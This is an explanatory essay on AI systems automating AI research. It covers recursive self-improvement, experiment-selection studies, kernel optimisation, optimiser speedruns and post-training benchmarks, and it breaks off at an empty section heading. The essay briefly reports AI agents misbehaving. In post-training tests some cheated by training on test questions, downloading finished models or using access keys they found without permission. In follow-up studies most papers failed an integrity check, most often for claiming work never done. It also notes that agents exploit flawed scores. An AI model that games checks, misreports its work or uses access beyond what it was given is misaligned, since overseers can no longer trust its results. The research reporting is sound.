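# AI systems that do AI research: when the loop could outpace institutions, and what limits it

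## What does it mean for AI systems to improve AI research?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making the next model better than the last, from choosing ideas to training and testing. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and they carry out a growing part of the experiments.

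Agents do most of this work. They are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent edits the files itself, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, whereas an early chatbot returned a snippet of code for an engineer to paste in.

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems. If better systems speed up the research, and faster research yields better systems, the pace might keep rising until the people who oversee AI (company reviewers, regulators, legislators, diplomats) can no longer keep up. This feedback loop might instead speed up research only modestly and then fade.

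### One development cycle

Economists who study automation break jobs down into tasks, usually with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. Its task descriptions are far too general for a frontier laboratory. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end). Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who drew up the list, admit that the ratings are quite subjective. The phases are useful for following a model through one cycle.

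A cycle begins when someone *decides* what to work on and where to put staff and chips. For example, a team might bet that a new way of generating practice problems will make the next model better at mathematics. People still make these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of agent use inside the company, staff set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what the company's agents write.

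Next comes *design*, in which the team turns the bet into a research idea and an engineering specification. People and agents share this phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who give Claude, the company's model, an underspecified problem and let it choose the method, while people still choose the goal.

To *build* is to write the code and assemble the datasets. Agents do most of the typing here, and people direct and review.

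The next phase, which Epoch AI calls *run*, covers training and evaluation runs, the hardware they use, and serving the finished model. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The computing power used to produce the model is its training compute. Before that, the team tests its practice problems on smaller models, in several variants, which uses experiment compute. Experiments can use much more compute than the final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. Agents do much of the monitoring during a run, and they are better at that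 than at some of the building. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves a trained model.

Someone must then *analyse* the results. Agents are good at tracing faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude had traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. People are still better at judging which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

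Last, the team has to *communicate* findings, feedback and decisions to the rest of the company. Agents now do some of this too. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. People still decide whether to use the practice problems to train the next big model. If they do, and the model improves as a result, the company uses it as the agent that builds and runs the next cycle.

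The phases of AI research do not all speed up at the same rate. As OpenAI concedes, the tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The idea of a runaway loop is older than any of these systems. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His more widely cited paper, *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could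 design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The steps before "unquestionably" are plausible enough, and they establish that each machine can produce a better successor, but not how long that takes. The argument is missing the premise that the difficulty of designing better machines does not grow faster than the machines improve.

Suppose the first such machine needs twelve months to design a successor that does research twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the entire infinite series would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes eighteen months and the third takes twenty-seven. In this second case, progress slows down even though every machine is a better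 designer than its predecessor.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the premise explicit and named it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned it into a question about growth rates, asking what returns a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive work in making better minds. Economists now use one number, the returns to research effort, or r, and a fully automated loop accelerates only while r stays above 1. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a favourable return might not be enough if the loop runs short of another input, such as compute or data.

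Good also pictured one machine that beats people at everything. The loop inside today's companies is messier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, describes how recursive improvement can run through people, agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, without any program rewriting its own code.

### Four meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

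People usually call the loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for at least four different things. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sorted through these meanings in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

In its loosest usage, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means any feedback from models to research. Whitfill and Cunningham find this usage in remarks by Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. By this standard, RSI has been under way in AI for years, as it has in computer chips, because better chips power the tools engineers use to design chips.

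A more demanding usage requires a lasting speed-up. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic on a "prosaic" RSI, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a more precise test. Each system must help build a successor that is more efficient at the next round of improvement, achieving as much with less effort or more with the same resources, and this pattern must continue from one generation to the next. If a company with a lasting speed-up also hired more people and bought more chips every year, it would be hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from the loop.

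Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Good's argument requires something at least this strong. Progress would have to keep speeding up even if the number of staff and chips stayed fixed. Capability that doubles every year is growing fast but not accelerating in this sense, because each doubling would have to take less time than the last.

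The last usage is about who does the work. Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company adds that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Autonomy and acceleration are different things, though many authors conflate them. A laboratory with no people in it could still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its machines improved. Research could also accelerate while people chose every direction, and Anthropic sketches a future roughly like this, in which efficiency gains compound. For this reason, Whitfill and Cunningham gave up on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

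The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has similarly drifted. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as the four-year series of doublings above would in theory. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which is the more useful meaning for anyone who has to plan for one.

### Software gains and hardware gains

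AI systems can improve their successors through hardware or software, and the two routes take very different amounts of time. Hardware gains are better chips and more of them. Software gains are everything else: better algorithms, data, code and research management, which let a company get more out of the chips it already has.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. Manufacturing an improved chip design or building a larger data centre takes years. The hardware route also has a financial version, in which better models earn more revenue and the revenue buys more compute. This is clearly happening already, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop.

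"Almost immediately" applies to some improvements more than others. Faster training code can be in use the same day, but a new base model first has to be trained, which can take three months or more.

Software gains are also substantial. Researchers often express a gain as a compute multiplier, the increase in training compute that would have given the same capability. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a given set of chips fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

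### Measuring a gain

To speak of a pace at all, one needs a measure of capability, and each of the three in common use leaves something out.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, though it may need far less time itself. Horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. However, the test tasks are tidier than research. Denain, Kwon and Ho point out that fine-tuning a small model differs from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code,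 with no clear criterion of success.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. This makes it easy to compare models across years, but like the benchmarks it combines, it is an imperfect measure of how well a model would do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

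Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has only been pretrained, predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants companies to adopt it as a common yardstick. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, and the effect of that omission can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

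Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute has also grown, so the speed-up may not be self-sustaining.

### Outpacing an institution

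An institution that oversees AI has to notice a change, decide what to do about it, and act. AI progress outpaces the institution when capability gains large enough to alter its decisions arrive faster than it can complete those three steps. A legislature can ignore a gain of a few points on the ECI, but it probably can't ignore the first model that can finish a month-long research project unsupervised.

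A regulator might need eighteen months to get from first evidence to a rule in force. If AI gains of a given size arrive every two years, the rule will still apply to the models it was written for, but if they arrive every six months, the regulator will be three gains behind when it takes effect. Progress can therefore outpace a slow institution without accelerating. A company safety team that can stop a training run in an afternoon might cope with a pace that would leave a treaty organisation years behind.

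Noticing may be the slowest step for anyone outside the companies. Chan and colleagues observe that developers use the relevant systems internally first, and could substantially automate research without anyone outside knowing. Several gains could then occur before a regulator's eighteen months had begun.

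## Can AI systems choose which experiments to run?

AI companies have more ideas than they can test. Agents have widened the gap, because they can propose a plausible change to a training recipe using very little compute, while testing it still ties up expensive chips. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue.

Choosing which experiments to run takes what researchers call research taste, meaning good judgment about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. People still make most of these choices. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that when METR assessed the risks from agents at four frontier companies in 2026, it saw no sign that any company left its research agenda or budget choices to its agents.

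### Experiment selection as a bet

A research team has a pool of candidate changes to a model, each of which would raise or lower the model's score by an unknown amount. The team can test only a few, so it guesses how much each would gain, tests the ones with the highest predicted gains and keeps whatever works.

If one idea in ten works and each test takes 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip), a team that picks ideas at random uses an average of 10,000 GPU-hours per success. A team that guesses well enough for one in four to work uses 4,000. Better guesses also save engineers' time, whereas agents that write experimental code faster save only that time. If experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, as estimated above, the compute savings from better guesses could be large.

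In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 could choose experiments by predicting their results. They assembled records of 2,653 real experiments, which had used an average of 65 GPU-hours each. Claude predicted the gain from changes whose results it had not seen, and picked three candidates from each pool of sixteen. The team measured regret, the gain lost by missing the best candidate in the pool. For one small language model, random picks had a regret of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure closely related to pretraining loss. Claude's picks had a regret of 0.0028, which fell to 0.0007 when Claude could also read the results of 320 earlier experiments on the same model.

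Extra reasoning barely improved how well Claude ranked the candidates. Wang and colleagues scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest setting. Records from other models' training also helped, though less. This kind of taste seems to come mostly from experience, which favours companies with large archives of old experiments, including failed ones.

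Past results can also mislead. Variants of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights during training, had mostly helped in other set-ups, so a simple statistical predictor predicted that one would help Nanochat, a small open-source model. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude, without any records of past results, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

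The language models in the pretraining tests were tiny, with fewer than 200 million parameters. Experiments near frontier scale cost far more, so there are fewer of them to learn from. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since no company chooses its experiments at random.

### Comparisons with human researchers

*TasteVal* (Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, 2026) is a more demanding test because it compares models with experts. Each model is given a fixed research problem, designs experiments, and draws conclusions from them. The same separate coding agent implements the experiments for every model, so that coding skill does not affect the result. The benchmark measures taste by how much experiment compute a model needs to match the expert's score, so a model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the taste.

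The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it needed a little under half the compute of the best expert attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or about fourfold. Some tasks had as few as two experts, and the best of two attempts may be well short of what the field could do. Still, a model that designs experiments at least as efficiently as a hired expert, for about a thirtieth of the cost, is already useful.

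A simpler test is to ask a model which of two ideas will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results and asked models which method had performed better. Even with a tool that retrieved older papers, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, which is about chance. After the team fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 later ones. The team checked whether the system simply favoured newer or longer ideas, or those from famous laboratories, and found at most a slight bias towards longer ones.

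The comparison with people was much smaller, covering only 45 of the pairs. Twenty-five specialists in language processing took part, with five judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each judgment, but a researcher about to commit weeks of work would presumably think for longer. The system also got 21 of 33 right on unpublished ideas, though random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of those ideas, which shows how much labour a poor choice could waste.

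In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Srujan Mule and two colleagues found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at forecasting which research ideas will succeed. The researchers have not yet measured whether a team that picks its ideas this way produces better research.

Anthropic's next-step comparison is closer to daily laboratory work. Its staff took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found a moment in each when the researcher had set off on a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.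 Across 129 moments, the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were judged better than the researcher's 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 64%.

All 129 moments were selected because the researcher's choice went badly, so a model could do well just by proposing something different. These figures therefore do not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

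How often a model would win overall depends on how common detours are. If a share *q* of decisions resemble the 129 bad moments and the rest resemble the 127 good ones, the model wins 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of the time. That passes one half only when *q* is above 0.68. A researcher would have to be going wrong at two decisions in three before it made sense to hand over every choice. (Real sessions also contain plenty of middling choices, which neither sample covers.)

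The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the handicap was the same for both models. Newer models seem better at proposing an alternative when a session is about to go wrong. But the researcher usually learns only afterwards that the session has gone wrong. Also, nobody carried out Claude's proposals, so the judge had to predict how they would have turned out.

### Projects with a score to raise

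When tests are cheap and the score is clear, an agent can make up for mediocre guesses by trying more things. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong project, published in April 2026, is the best-known case. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The project had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap recovered:

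(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and recovered 97%. The agents took 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, roughly $22 an hour.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Those choices made the agents' approach possible, because a bad idea wasted only one run and showed up immediately in the score. A flawed score would have undermined this, because agents can exploit it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had become very good at the small version of the problem, and picking a small version that predicts the large one takes research taste.

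The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that featured in a *Nature* paper in March 2026, covers more of the process. It generates its own research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three of its papers went to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and its makers withdrew it as agreed beforehand, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

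That is an achievement for an automated system, but it isn't evidence of taste. Wen and colleagues point out that the system's makers picked the three papers by hand from its 256 candidates, because AI judges were often unreliable. Acceptance is also a noisy signal. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

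### Questions without a score

Much research has no metric to improve. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test of agents on research of this kind, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. People who had spent months on the same questions graded the agents' papers. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy on new data.

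For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for GPUs. The agents did all of the research engineering on their own, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators on the project had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

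The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to the ones they had tried themselves. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small tests with synthetic or hand-picked data. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it kept working on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had committed to an approach too quickly, read too much into the first results and never returned to their other ideas.

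Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, and most of the failures recurred. But this time the agent overspent, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Hiding the source may not have helped much, because reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) who were not told who wrote a research proposal still labelled the AI-written ones as AI-generated in 86% of reviews. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. The core team discloses that it includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it released the reviews and the logs it could make public so that others can check the work. I would put little weight on the exact scores and more on the logs, which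 show the same mistakes with two different models.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts an older result that fits the same pattern. Reviewers had judged research ideas written by a language model to be more novel than researchers' ideas. Once experts carried out both sets, that advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher. An idea can be rated highly for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

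Newer models have not closed the gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields. Scientists behind the original papers supplied the direction and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet, so the agents did not have to choose the question. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for claiming work that the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while six of the nine agents never passed it. The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it missed one condition. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

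Kanke tested how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they run them. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers, proposed five small follow-up experiments at a time and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results. Of 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

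The models' first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, because the models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they had written them. No person labelled any of this. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so they may have had little reason to rank carefully. Even so, a company that let these models choose its experiments would mostly get the obvious next step.

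### Is taste one more skill?

Anthropic accepts that humans still choose which problems to work on, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment this requires. It gives two reasons why this may not hold the loop back. First, models may learn this judgment in time, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny after failing at it for a while. Second, most progress is incremental. Ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires the judgment to choose problems, people could spend most of their time setting direction and guide far more work than before.

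Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped run the shadow evaluations, are more sceptical in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect quick progress on tasks with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but do not think this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress. They leave open how quickly more targeted training could give agents the judgment they lack, and plan to keep running shadow evaluations to find out.

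For choices between well-defined experiments, the evidence favours Anthropic's position. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from chance to 77% after it was trained on past outcomes, and Claude's rankings improved sharply when it had records to read. Both gains depended on someone having already run the experiments and recorded the results. Such records are much harder to collect for research agendas, because a company chooses few of them, each takes months or years to play out, and nobody finds out what the rejected agendas would have produced.

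AI reviewers might fill some of that gap. In the shadow evaluations, they rejected the agents' weak papers fairly consistently and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so a company could try using their verdicts as a training signal. But both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything.

The incremental progress Anthropic describes still requires taste, because deciding what to scale up is also a choice of experiment, and often the most expensive one. But much of the work involves choices with quick feedback and plenty of past examples, which models already handle well. If most progress happens this way, agents could speed up research a great deal without the judgment they lacked in the shadow evaluations. The work left to people would still limit the speedup. If people choose the directions,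 and that is 5% of the work, research goes at most twenty times faster even if agents do the rest instantly.

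## How do AI systems improve the training of their successors?

A good experimental result improves the next model only once someone builds it in, which can happen in four ways. Agents can rewrite the low-level code that takes up time in a training run, so that the run finishes sooner. They can improve the model's architecture or its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), so that the model learns more from the same computation. They can take over post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. They can also produce the examples and practice tasks that the next model learns from.

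### Faster code

Most of a training run consists of a few operations, such as multiplying large matrices, repeated an enormous number of times. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of these operations on an AI chip. Two kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds, depending on how they divide the work and move data around the chip. Writing kernels is well suited to automation because a computer can quickly check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes.

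The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with a few other versions and their scores.
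3. A language model proposes an edit. The 2025 system used a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluation function, starting with cheap tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. The loop found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs.

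AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The two figures imply that this kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity, according to *AlphaEvolve Paid Back Its R&D Bill in Year One* (Nestler, 2026). Savings like these are worth a lot of money at Google's size, but a 1% cut would shorten a three-month training run by less than a day.

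A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna probably gained so much more than Google because its code had more room for improvement.

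People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions.

Later systems give the model more than a score. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) also returns error logs, timings and hardware details after each attempt. *AVO* (2026) uses a general coding agent for the editing step, without changing the agent for kernel work. In *CAKE* (2026), an agent wrote a kernel for a new type of model without seeing the official version's source code, and its kernel ran 2.05 times as fast. Another CAKE kernel, proposed as a change to FlashInfer, a public library for running language models, cut running time by 18–23%. Once engineers accept a change like this, everyone who uses the library, including competitors, benefits from it.

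### Anthropic's training-speed test

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

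Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Experts have already done a lot of work on the code for frontier training runs, so there is less left to gain. AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to what one optimised kernel can do in a frontier run. A small program also avoids some of the problems that slow down a frontier run, such as moving data between thousands of chips and recovering when some of them fail.

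The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the comparison with people, since every model faced the same task. That comparison gives the time a researcher needs to reach a factor of 4, but not how far the same researcher would get in a week.

### Better optimisers and architectures

A faster kernel hardly changes what a model learns, but a new optimiser or architecture does, so the only real test of a new design is to train a model with it and see how well the model does.

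The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR (2026) sorted the records by the depth and origin of the idea behind each one. A shallow record might come from a newer software library or a changed setting, while a breakthrough had to be new research that others adopted widely. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speed-up of about 21 times. Because speed-ups multiply, deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries gave a speed-up of 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. Much of the contest was therefore catching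 up with published research, especially in the first twenty records. These figures fit Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental, though they exclude any benefit a deep idea had outside the contest.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human contributor. The agents improved how a kernel used memory, for example, or adjusted the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records look much the same. The teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used, and nobody knows how many attempts failed before these records. In a later note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI contributions to such problems are generally biased towards successes.

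METR estimates that each 1% of speed-up in these records took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it stresses that this is very uncertain (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides a more controlled comparison, covering 153 unattended runs by 18 models. The agents had to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, so faster code did not help. They had no internet access and started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

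None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. The stronger models were better at experimenting. Weaker models would abandon an idea after a single run or because of a bug in their own code, while stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

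The scores come from each model's best run, and the ideas may have been in the models' training data. Even so, an agent that can rediscover most of two years of optimiser tuning in nine days would save a research team a lot of work if the results carry over to larger models.

### Post-training

Post-training includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers. An agent that does post-training well produces a better model without a separate step to adopt the result.

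*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can post-train a model unaided. An agent has ten hours and a single H100 chip to raise the score of one of four small base models on one of seven benchmarks. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation or swap in another model. An AI judge looks for cheating, and an agent caught cheating gets the base model's score.

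In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a four-billion-parameter model better at writing Python functions. It collected 203,000 training examples and filtered out any that resembled the test questions. The first training run timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, added a missing configuration file and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0 to 37%. The work cost $4.62 in model use, plus chip rental.

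In March 2026, the best agent on *PostTrainBench* averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. The paper's later conference version reported 27.9% for the best agent. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2% and reported 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training gains little.

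| Target (scores in %) | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average, all seven | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

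Agents closed 36% of the gap to the official models in March and 72% in November. But part of the gap is easy to close. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raises their average score to 18.1%, partly because they otherwise often fail to follow the required answer format.

On PostTrainBench, models trained by AI agents already beat the official models at calling software functions, even though the official models had far more compute. But the agents can sacrifice every other skill for one benchmark, while an official model has to be good at everything at once. PostTrainBench does not test the harder job of improving one skill without damaging the others.

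*TrainExplorer* also looked at why agents fall short. Most stay with the first training strategy they think of, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Claude Code running GLM-5.2 switched strategy only 9.5% of the time and scored 31.7%. TrainExplorer gives the same model a library of over 300 papers to choose strategies from, and makes it change one component at a time so it can tell which changes helped. Its agents switched 37.5% of the time. In a test on one base model, removing the library lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%.

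Some agents cheated by training on test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission.

### Generated data and practice environments

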